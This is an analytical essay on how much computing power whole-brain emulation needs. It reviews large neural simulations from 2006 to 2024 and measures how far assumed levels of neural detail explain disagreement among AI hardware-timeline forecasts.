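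The two sets of dates are easy to mix up, especially since both give 2019 for level 4 on the supercomputer trend. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon confused them in a draft of their paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They wrote that computers would be able to emulate a brain's spiking network by 2019, or its metabolites and neurotransmitters by 2029. Muehlhauser was posting parts of the paper online for feedback, as in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, and a reader pointed out that 2029 is only the memory date for the more detailed level, whose processing date is 2044. The mistake made the more detailed emulation look 15 years closer, or 58 years closer on the commodity trend, and made the level of detail seem to matter much less than it does in the roadmap.

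An emulation needs both enough memory and enough processing power, so the later of the two dates determines when the hardware is sufficient. Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be the later one and called it the more serious problem. In practice, memory has often been the tighter limit. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the speed of the connections between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain.

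In the roadmap's data, memory capacity per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, but access times took almost 19 years to improve by the same factor. A level 5 model has to go through 10¹⁶ bytes 10,000 times a second, which means moving 10²⁰ bytes per second (own calculation). Sandberg and Bostrom expected that emulations might have to spread the work over more processors, each with its own memory, but they didn't estimate when a machine could move data that fast.

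## Large brain simulations and the dates drawn from them

The computing speeds in the 2008 roadmap come from multiplying assumed quantities. By then, researchers had run models of millions of neurons on supercomputers, and the time a run takes shows how much computing a given level of detail requires in practice.

### The cost of one simulated second

Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran the largest simulation of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons up to 2006. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, it had 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses, equivalent to 16 square centimetres of cortex. The computer, an IBM Blue Gene with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Scaling this up to a human brain takes three steps (own calculation).

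1. To run in real time, the model would need 11.5 × 10¹² × 5,942 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. That is about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per neuron, or 3 × 10²⁰ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.
3. It is also about 6 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per synapse, or 6 × 10²¹ for a brain of 10¹⁵ synapses.

The totals differ twentyfold because the model had only 500 synapses per neuron, while the human brain has about 10,000 by these counts. Most of the computing went to synapses, so the higher total is probably the better estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron is the computer's speed divided by the number of neurons. It doesn't account for how much slower than real time the simulation ran, so scaling it up to a real-time human brain would give a total about 6,000 times too low.

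The roadmap's corrected speed for level 5, 10²¹ FLOP/s, falls between the two totals. The agreement is partly luck, since the roadmap assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron and Djurfeldt used six. At 1,200 FLOPs per compartment per millisecond, Djurfeldt's neurons would have needed only 1/400 of the computing power that the run implies (own calculation). The rest is due to synapses and to the gap between a supercomputer's nominal speed and the speed a real program reaches.

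At about the same time, a team at IBM ran a less detailed model on a similar computer. The model had 8 million of Izhikevich's simple spiking neurons with 6,300 synapses each, and it ran only ten times slower than real time on 4,096 processors. A Blue Gene with twice as many processors had a nominal speed of 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so IBM's computer had about half that speed, similar to Djurfeldt's. Scaled up to a human brain in the same way, IBM's model would need 1 to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (own calculation).

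This is the closest the early simulations come to measuring how much more computation level 5 needs than level 4. The more detailed model needed about 200 times as much computation per neuron and 2,700 times as much per synapse. Computers would take 9 to 13 years to make up that difference on the roadmap's supercomputer trend, and 15 to 22 years on its commodity trend (own calculation). The corrected roadmap gives a smaller gap of 7 or 12 years.

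The comparison somewhat favors the simple model, because its neurons fired at a low rate and the computation it needs depends on how often they fire. Modha (2007) reported that a larger version, with 55 million neurons, took nine seconds to run one simulated second for each hertz of average firing rate. At an average of ten spikes per second, one simulated second would have taken a minute and a half.

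### Blue Brain and the ten-year claim

In May 2005 IBM and the Brain Mind Institute at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, launched the Blue Brain Project under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Its first goal was a software copy of one cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex. The copy would have 10,000 neurons with realistic branches and working ion channels, joined by 10 to 100 million synapses. This amount of detail is level 5 of the ladder. The project planned to run the copy in real time at 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

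In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom extrapolated from this plan to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for the entire brain. The column works out to 2.3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per neuron, so his total implies a brain of about 9 billion neurons. He may have been thinking of the cortex alone. With the 10¹¹ neurons he used in the original paper, the total would have been 2 × 10²⁰ (own calculation). This roughly tenfold increase would delay the hardware date by three to five years at his doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

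Bostrom also wrote that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence. That depends on what counts as success. A column that ran at the planned speed would show how much computing power such a model needs. It would give an upper bound for intelligence only if the simulated tissue also did what real tissue does, and 10,000 neurons cut off from the rest of a brain do little that anyone could check.

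In an early interview for Boston University's *Mind over matter*, Markram said that the project would probably "outlive all of us". But by July 2009 he was claiming that he could build a detailed, functional human brain within a decade, as BBC News reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*.

Hardware improvements alone would probably not have supplied enough computing power. A brain has ten million times as many neurons as the column, but on the roadmap's faster trend, a fixed budget would buy only about 6,000 times more computing in 2019 than in 2005. The remaining factor of 1,600 would have had to come from a much larger budget, better software or a less detailed model (own calculation).

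### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009, four months after Markram's claim, a team led by the IBM computer scientist Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. Modha (2009) gives its size as 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors, 144 terabytes of memory and a speed of about 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Modha gives the slowdown as a factor of 83 in one place and 100 to 1,000 in another.

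Each neuron was a point neuron, a single compartment without branches. It added up its inputs, fired, and adapted its firing rate. The synapses were more elaborate. They had four types of channel and could change strength. A statistical map of the cat's cortex determined most of the wiring.

Modha predicted that a near real-time simulation at human scale might become possible in 2019, on a computer with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 4 petabytes of memory. The speed follows from the cat-scale run, whose model was about 4.5% of the size of a human cortex and ran at 1/83 of real time. Running a full-size model in real time would therefore take 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (own calculation). If the slowdown had been 1,000, the result would have been about 10¹⁹. Modha got the year by extending the trend in the speed of the world's top supercomputers.

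Markram responded with an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a scam. Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) reproduces his first objection, that point neurons have no branches or detailed ion channels and so leave out "99.999% of the brain". Modha's claim was narrower than the headlines. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he kept telling journalists that he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. He was working towards brain-inspired chips for the US defence research agency DARPA, so it made sense to find out how much simple neurons could do. Markram wanted to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the ion channels might well matter.

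Neither of them could show that his level of detail was the right one. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that his field had no theory of which part of the brain is the basic unit of cognition. Markram thought it was the neuron, but Olds saw no way to rule out ion channels or synaptic spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* proposed comparing the two models directly. It also pointed out that both behaved more like a brain in deep sleep or an epileptic seizure than like a cat, because neither had senses or muscles.

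Markram and Modha disagreed about how much neural detail a model needed, but both expected a human-scale model by about 2019. Scaling Blue Brain's column to 10¹¹ neurons would take over 200 times the computing power that Modha thought sufficient (own calculation). On the same hardware trend, Markram's date should have been at least about nine years later. The dates matched because he was more optimistic than Modha about everything else.

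### What happened to the 2019 dates

Nobody had a working model of a human brain in 2019. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) recounts that the European Union had taken up goals related to Blue Brain's in its Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. That project ended in 2023, also without producing a working model of a human brain.

Modha's hardware forecast was much more accurate than Markram's promise. Zanichelli and colleagues list the supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory in 2024. Both figures exceed Modha's requirements, so his date was at most about five years too early. El Capitan is about 130 times too slow for a model with Blue Brain's detail (own calculation).

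Simulations kept growing in the meantime. In 2013 a team used Japan's K computer, named for its target speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer Used to Create Giant Neuronal Network Simulation*. The team wanted to test the limits of the software and the machine.

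In the largest well-documented run, in 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on more than 14,000 graphics chips. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, credit it as the first at this scale to use measured biological constraints and attempt a cognitive task. Lu's team fitted the model to brain scans of people at rest and during a visual task. But the neurons were simple and all of one type, and there were 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Lu's team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one co-author's brain, and the model simulated about five minutes of activity at 1/120 of real-time speed.

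The table scales each run to a real-time human brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses (own calculation, from nominal computer speeds).

| Simulation | Neuron model | Slowdown | FLOP/s, scaled by neurons | FLOP/s, scaled by synapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Djurfeldt, 2006 | Six compartments | 5,942 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| IBM, 40% of mouse scale, 2006 | Point | 10 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
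| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | Point | 83 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| K computer, 2013 | Point | 2,400 | 1 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Fudan, 2024 | Point | 120 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

The four simulations with point neurons differ by a factor of about 1,000, as much as the gap between IBM's and Djurfeldt's levels of detail. Some of this difference must come from firing rates and time steps, which varied between the simulations, but much of it probably comes from software. IBM wrote its simulator for Blue Gene, while the K computer ran a general-purpose program that also works on a laptop. A measured computing requirement therefore applies to a particular program on a particular machine, and it can mislead a forecaster about as badly as an assumed one. Using the K computer's run instead of IBM's first one would have moved the date for point neurons by 11 to 19 years.

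### The hardware a human emulation needs now

Schons, who co-led the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 20,000 graphics chips. The speed equals the roadmap's corrected figure for level 4. For a mouse brain, he estimates 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and about 20 chips. The 2025 report's figure for the mouse is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times lower, so even people who work together can produce estimates this far apart for the same level of detail.

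The difference may come from how often the program updates its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that updating them only when spikes arrive would cut the computation needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. Few programs for graphics chips can do this yet, and the reduction is smaller in densely connected networks where spikes arrive all the time.

They also considered a more complex model, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. They think simulating a human brain this way would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which has 100,000 chips and a theoretical speed of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s at low precision. Djurfeldt's six-compartment run suggests that at least three times that speed would be needed. Neither of their models includes the long-term changes in synapses that memory requires.

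Moving data is now a bigger obstacle than raw computing speed. The Fudan simulation ran slowly mostly because its chips spent their time waiting for messages from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, peak computing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of exchanging data between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 4 years for computing, 10 for memory access and 14 for communication (own calculation).

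Slow communication between processors affects some levels of neural detail more than others. A simulation can keep everything that happens inside a neuron on one processor and send only the time and place of each spike to the others, as some early simulations did. Adding compartments to each neuron then multiplies the computation but hardly changes the communication between processors. If communication is what limits a simulation's speed, more detail inside the neuron could add less time than expected from FLOP counts, at least up to a point. Wang and Aimone expect that learning and dendrites may eventually make neurons, rather than synapses, the main computational burden.

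### Flies, mice and missing data

Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that computers could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies with compartment models. The roundworm *C. elegans* needs even less computing power because it has about 300 neurons. Schons estimated that a single chip from the 1980s could run 2,000 simple model neurons. Yet there is still no complete emulation of any of these animals. Hardware has been powerful enough to simulate the worm for some forty years, but researchers still lack the data to set the model's parameters.

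Better data has improved simulations of the fly brain. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum remarked that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, did roughly that, using a map of the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain that other scientists had spent five years digitizing. The Berkeley group gave each neuron a simple rule for turning inputs into firing, fed a sugar signal into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for both feeding and grooming. However, the group had to silence most of the virtual brain to get this result, and the model does not simulate flight, learning or courtship.

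Researchers have modelled only regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. The largest piece of mouse brain with densely mapped wiring is one cubic millimetre, and people have checked only about 2% of its neurons for tracing errors. The best recording methods capture the activity of about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at a time, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

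Mapping a brain's wiring has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, because software can check its own tracing, researchers can swell tissue until an ordinary microscope resolves the synapses, and protein labels can give each neuron its own colour.

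He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years and that costs could be ten times higher. The human budget still looks optimistic, because he extrapolates from current prices that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion. The emulations would be generic brains assembled from many individuals, not copies of a particular person.

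Unlike the roadmap, Schons doesn't calculate his dates from FLOP/s. The level of neural detail affects them through the data a simulation needs. If simulating neurons accurately turns out to require hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, that data has to be collected from real tissue, and its price can't be projected from a steady trend. His dates also aren't forecasts of AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

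### What a simulation's size shows

In 2005, Izhikevich ran the first simulation with about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. It had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, and a cluster of 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. The computers could not store that many connections, so the program regenerated each one whenever it was needed. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this design ill suited to emulation, since an emulation has to keep the wiring of a real brain.

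A large brain simulation shows that the computer has enough memory, that the program can divide the work among thousands of processors, and how long the work takes. IBM's cat-scale simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, and deserved it as a computing achievement. But researchers usually choose the number of neurons to fit the computer they have. A bigger model that simulates each neuron in the same way is no more realistic than a smaller one, and may be less realistic if the extra wiring is guesswork.

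Realistic-looking activity is better evidence, though still weak. When Modha's team stimulated the cat-scale model, activity spread much as it does in real cortex, and the model alternated between active and quiet periods as a sleeping brain does. But many different networks might do the same. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that different sets of parameters can produce similar outputs, and that researchers often can't tell from recordings alone which set is right. They want models to predict what happens when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off.

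A simulation's failure is also hard to interpret. If a model with point neurons behaves wrongly, its neurons may be too simple, its wiring may be wrong, or it may lack a body to send it signals. In his letter, Markram assumed the neurons were too simple, but the cat-scale model had all three problems.

The fly model is more informative than any of the giant simulations because it uses a fly's real wiring. It suggests that simple neurons are enough for the feeding circuit, which sets an upper limit on the detail needed for that behaviour, but not for flight or learning. To compare levels of detail properly, researchers would run the same wiring with point neurons and with multi-compartment neurons, then see which version better predicts recordings that neither was fitted to. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend gathering wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish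 and flies, which would make such tests possible on existing hardware.

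## How much of the disagreement the level of detail explains

Most of the very high estimates of the brain's speed did not include a date for AI's arrival. The table lists the main forecasts that gave both a speed and a date. Each decade time is either the one the forecaster used or the one his dates imply.

| Forecast | Level | Operations per second | Event dated | Machine price | Decade time (years) | Date |
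| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1974 | Single neurons, as switches | 10¹² | Hardware for AI | A few billion dollars | 5 | About 1984 |
| Moravec, 1978 | Single neurons, as switches | 10¹² | Hardware for AI | $1 million | 3.3 | 1988 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Groups of neurons | 10¹³ | Hardware for AI | $10 million | 5 | Before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Groups of neurons | 10¹³ | Hardware for AI | $1,000 | 5 | By 2030 |
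| Moravec, 1998 | Groups of neurons | 10¹⁴ | Hardware for AI | $1,000 | 3.3 to 6.6 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Groups of neurons | 10¹⁴ | Hardware for AI | About $100 million | 3.3 or 5 | 2004 or 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Single neurons | 10¹⁷ | Hardware for AI | About $100 million | 3.3 or 5 | 2015 or 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Hardware for AI | $1,000 | 2.9 | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain regions | 10¹⁶ | Hardware for AI | $1,000 | 2.3 to 2.7 | About 2020 |
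| Kurzweil, 2005 | Synapses and dendrites | 10¹⁹ | Hardware for emulation | $1,000 | 2.3 to 2.7 | Early 2030s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Level 4, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | Hardware for emulation | $1 million, as stated | 3.7 or 6.4 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Level 5, electrophysiology | 10²² | Hardware for emulation | $1 million, as stated | 3.7 or 6.4 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Level 6, metabolome | 10²⁵ | Hardware for emulation | $1 million, as stated | 3.7 or 6.4 | 2044 or 2087 |
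| Modha, 2009 | Point neurons | 10¹⁸ | Hardware for a simulation | Top supercomputer | Supercomputer records | 2019 |

The 2008 roadmap also gives dates for level 3 and levels 7 to 10. Markram's promise of a working brain model within ten years is missing because he gave no speed for it. Bostrom's price comes from his remark that a machine twice as fast as the 1997 record cost $94 million.

None of the forecasts of AI in the table assumes more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. The higher figures are all for emulations or simulations.

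The level of detail doesn't determine the estimated speed. Kurzweil counted synapses in 1999 and scaled up models of brain regions in 2005, but his figure fell only from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ because he rounded up to be cautious. The level assigned to an estimate can also be uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom assigned Bostrom's own 10¹⁷ to level 5, although his formula contains only neurons, synapses and signals, which would normally make it level 4.

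### The same price and trend for everyone

To isolate the effect of the brain estimates, suppose every forecaster had $1 million and used the roadmap's price formulas. The table gives the resulting dates, rounded down to whole years, for a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years and every 6.4 years (own calculation).

| Estimate | Operations per second | Published hardware date | Faster trend | Slower trend |
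| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | 1984 to late 1990s | 2004 | 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2010 or 2030 | 2007 | 2011 |
| Moravec, 1998, and Bostrom's lower figure | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2020s | 2011 | 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for AI | 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | 2019 | 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019 | 2020 | 2032 |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 2015 or 2024 | 2022 | 2036 |
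| Kurzweil, 2005, for emulation | 10¹⁹ | Early 2030s | 2030 | 2049 |
| Thagard | 10²³ | None | 2044 | 2074 |
| Hameroff | 10²⁶ | None | 2056 | 2093 |
| Tuszynski | 10²⁸ | None | 2063 | 2106 |

From 1988 on, the estimates behind the AI forecasts range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, a difference of about 15 years on the faster trend and 25 on the slower one. Going from Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ to the molecular counts adds another 25 to 75 years, but Thagard, Hameroff and Tuszynski never published those dates.

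Grace's 2015 comparison with a worker paid $100 an hour shows a similar pattern. Moravec's estimate gave a date of 2009 and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ gave about 2019, while the roadmap's levels 4 to 6 gave dates from 2027 to 2055. She called the whole period a "half-century long haze", but the two estimates meant for AI, Moravec's and Kurzweil's, are only about ten years apart.

A larger budget can make up for only some of these differences. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the 2015 price of hardware that matches the brain's computing speed at $2 an hour if that speed is 10^13.5 FLOP/s, and $700 billion an hour if it is 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If these estimates were a thousand times too low, the lower price would rise to $2,000 an hour, which a government could easily pay, and the higher to $700 trillion an hour, which nobody could.

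The effect of the brain estimate also grows when hardware improves slowly. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) found that hardware prices were then falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer term. It used the same kind of formula as the one for hardware parity to calculate when human-level hardware would cost no more than a person. A fairly narrow range for the brain estimate put that date between 14 years in the past and 22 years in the future, a span of 36 years. A very wide range stretched the span to 130 years, from 31 years in the past to 99 in the future. AI Impacts settled on a 30% chance that the hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

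The unit of measurement matters too. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication instead of arithmetic, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a network that a machine can pass messages along each second. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives the brain between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The record in late 2014 was 0.23 × 10¹⁴, so the best supercomputer had already reached the low end of that range. At 2015 prices, this much communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and AI Impacts expected the cost to fall to $100 an hour in about seven to 13 years, between 2022 and 2028.

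Those dates fall between Grace's dates for Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ and for the metabolome, and overlap with the one for spiking neurons. The method assumes that only the signals between neurons matter and ignores what happens inside the cells. Still, it is a fairly independent check on the synapse-level estimates, because it doesn't require guessing how many operations a spike is equivalent to.

### The same brain for everyone

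Suppose instead that all the forecasters had agreed on 10¹⁶ operations per second. The machines in the table since 1988 cost from $1,000 to about $100 million. That range puts the hardware date between 2011 and 2030 on the faster trend, and between 2017 and 2049 on the slower one (own calculation). The forecasters' prices differed by five orders of magnitude and their brain estimates for AI by four, so they disagreed more about how much someone would spend than about how fast the brain is.

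The assumed rate of hardware improvement affects the forecast less if the machine is expensive, because less improvement is needed. Starting from the roadmap's 2008 supercomputer price, a $1 million machine reaches 10¹⁶ in 2016 if hardware improves tenfold every 2.9 years, as Kurzweil assumed in 1999, and in 2027 if a tenfold improvement takes 6.4 years. For a $1,000 machine, the dates are 2025 and 2046 (own calculation). Because Kurzweil preferred $1,000 machines, his forecasts were especially sensitive to his optimism about hardware.

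Forecasters also dated different events. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test about nine years after the hardware arrived. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, David Waltz predicted in 1988 that human-level hardware would arrive in 2017 and said that AI itself might take another 20 years. In 2015 the AI researcher Richard Sutton gave even odds that the software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware. Confusing a hardware date with an AI date can therefore cause an error of up to 20 years, about as much as the date varies across the entire range of brain estimates used for AI.

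### What moved the published dates

Nine of the hardware dates for AI come from forecasts made in 1988 or later, counting both of Bostrom's dates for each level, and they range from 2004 to 2030. The earliest is Bostrom's, for 10¹⁴ operations per second. The latest is Moravec's, even though his brain estimate of 10¹³ is the lowest of the nine, because he was forecasting when a $1,000 machine would reach that speed.

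The brain estimates explain little of the disagreement, because higher speeds were only weakly associated with later dates. With Moravec's "2020s" counted as 2025, the correlation between the date and the logarithm of the speed is 0.16, which means that speed accounts for about 2% of the variance in the dates (own calculation).

Another check gives every forecaster Moravec's 10¹⁴ but keeps their own prices and trends. Moravec's two 1988 forecasts move to 2015 and 2035, Kurzweil's move to about 2012 and 2015, and Bostrom's upper pair becomes identical to his lower pair. The dates then run from 2004 to 2035, so removing the disagreement about the brain widens the spread by five years (own calculation). This happens because Kurzweil had combined a high brain estimate with fast hardware, and Moravec had combined a low one with a cheap machine, so their assumptions partly cancelled out.

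The level of detail still mattered. With the same price and trend, the nine brain estimates would have given dates with a standard deviation of 6 to 10 years, compared with 8 for the published dates (own calculation). The differences between the estimates were large enough to produce a similar spread, but other choices hid their effect. The effect is clear where one author kept those choices fixed. Bostrom's dates for his two levels are 11 or 16 years apart, and the level accounts for 41% of the variance in the roadmap's printed dates for levels 4 to 6.

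Adding the table's eight dates for emulations and simulations raises the share of the disagreement explained by the assumed speed from 2% to about 61%, taking "early 2030s" as 2032 (own calculation). However, six of the eight dates come from the roadmap, which was designed to vary the level of detail. The level of detail is also tied to the event being forecast, because forecasters used the highest speeds only for emulation.

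With so few dates, adding or removing forecasts can change the percentages a lot. Leaving out Moravec's 2030 raises the share explained by speed from 2% to 28%. Adding his three forecasts from the 1970s to the original nine raises it to 40%, because they combine the lowest speed with the earliest dates (own calculation). But reducing the brain estimate from 10¹³ to 10¹² brings a date forward by only four to six years, and the 1970s forecasts are 12 to 26 years earlier than Moravec's 2010 date. Most of that gap came from his hopes for very cheap computers or a national project.

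The forecasts are also not independent. Bostrom took his lower figure from Moravec and thanked Hanson and Sandberg for suggestions on the paper. He and Sandberg then wrote the roadmap together. Kurzweil also used the retina, though he had a second estimate from hearing. The hardware data overlap too. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the economist William Nordhaus's history of computer performance relied partly on Moravec's 1988 figures. The nine dates come from three people, who all relied at least partly on estimates from the retina. The dates can show that the level of detail didn't dominate the disagreement among these forecasts, but not how much it would matter in a larger group of independent ones.

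### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

The roadmap's table treated every level of detail equally. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) assigned probabilities to the levels and to the other uncertainties.

1. The model drew a level at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5) and typically varying by about one level. This fixed the speed required.
2. It drew a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely.
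3. It fitted an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical hardware data, so that computing power grew quickly at first and eventually levelled off. The level, budget and curve together gave the hardware date.
4. It chose a year within the next 30 for serious research on scanning to begin. Success took about another ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
5. It drew the time needed for neuroscience from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years, starting from the same year.
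6. Emulation arrived when hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

Sandberg ran the simulation 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, with a quarter before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The early arrivals spanned many levels of detail, not only the coarse ones. A run could finish early because a simple model of the brain was enough, or because the project was well funded, quick or lucky with hardware. For instance, a budget of $1 billion instead of $1 million offsets the printed difference between levels 5 and 6. Late arrivals more often involved demanding levels, since a large budget and good hardware could only partly compensate.

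As in Bostrom's forecast, the level of detail affects the date only when hardware arrives last. In the 43% of scenarios where neuroscience or scanning came last, a coarser model just made each emulation cheaper to run, so there would be more of them at first. Sandberg called this overshoot, and in some runs a project could afford billions of copies from the start.

The model's medians also understate the effect of the level because they exclude runs in which emulation never arrived. This happened in 20% of runs, when hardware levelled off before it was fast enough, and it is more likely at demanding levels. Sandberg thought emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it required more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he described as roughly the proteome level. That would be 10³³ instructions per second, but the roadmap's figure for the proteome is 10²⁶ FLOP/s, so either the unit or the description of the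 level seems to be wrong.

Changing the hardware data greatly affected which technology came last. With Nordhaus's data, the shares became 32% for hardware, 51% for neuroscience and 17% for scanning. The median moved only five years, to 2059, but the share of runs that never reached emulation rose from 20% to 51%. Nordhaus's data imply weaker computers in the long run, so many of the hardest cases never reached emulation instead of reaching it late.

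The shape of the curve mattered even more. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, the median moved 51 years later, to 2115, without a change to any assumption about the brain. By comparison, going from level 5 to level 6 in the roadmap's printed table adds 11 or 19 years. The exponential gave a later date, even though it never levels off, because it followed the slower long-term trend and missed the faster growth after 2000.

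Sandberg described the model as little more than his own guesses combined. The neuroscience guess is the weakest, because he thought researchers would learn what kind of problem they faced too late to help a forecast. Still, the model shows why the assumed level of detail can matter a lot for the date when adequate hardware arrives and much less for the date of emulation.

### Do hardware-based forecasts differ from others?

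Some forecasters dated AI's arrival without estimating the brain's speed. If their dates are much like those of forecasters who did estimate it, the calculation may have contributed less than it seemed to. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions they labelled expert put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did a similar share of those they labelled non-expert.

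Armstrong and Sotala were particularly critical of arguments that go straight from Moore's law to AI. They distinguished "grind", steady work whose progress follows a trend, from insight, whose timing nobody knows how to predict. Forecasters who rely on computing power treat AI as grind, which is valid only if they show that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. Their objection applies equally at every level of neural detail, because a better count of synapses doesn't show that no new insight is needed.

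Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the person making it was an expert. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was an error, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the original finding.

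Predictions that relied on unexplained authority looked much like predictions that came with a model or another argument. Grace didn't find this surprising, because the same people made both kinds. Kurzweil, for instance, gave nearly the same date whether or not he mentioned hardware. That fits the idea that some forecasters already had a date in mind and used the hardware calculation to support it, though it would also happen if Kurzweil did the calculation once and then quoted the result for years.

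AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same data, with duplicates removed and 65 predictions left. The median prediction was that AI would be more likely than not by 2037. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI to be about the same number of years away. If everyone had compared a fixed estimate of the brain's computing power with improving computers, later forecasters should have expected a shorter wait. This is only weak evidence, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another.

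The forecast dates varied with who made them. In forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on artificial general intelligence and 2051 for other AI researchers. That 18-year difference is as large as many of the differences between levels of detail, and it may come from who chooses to work on general intelligence as much as from what they know. Surveys also tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

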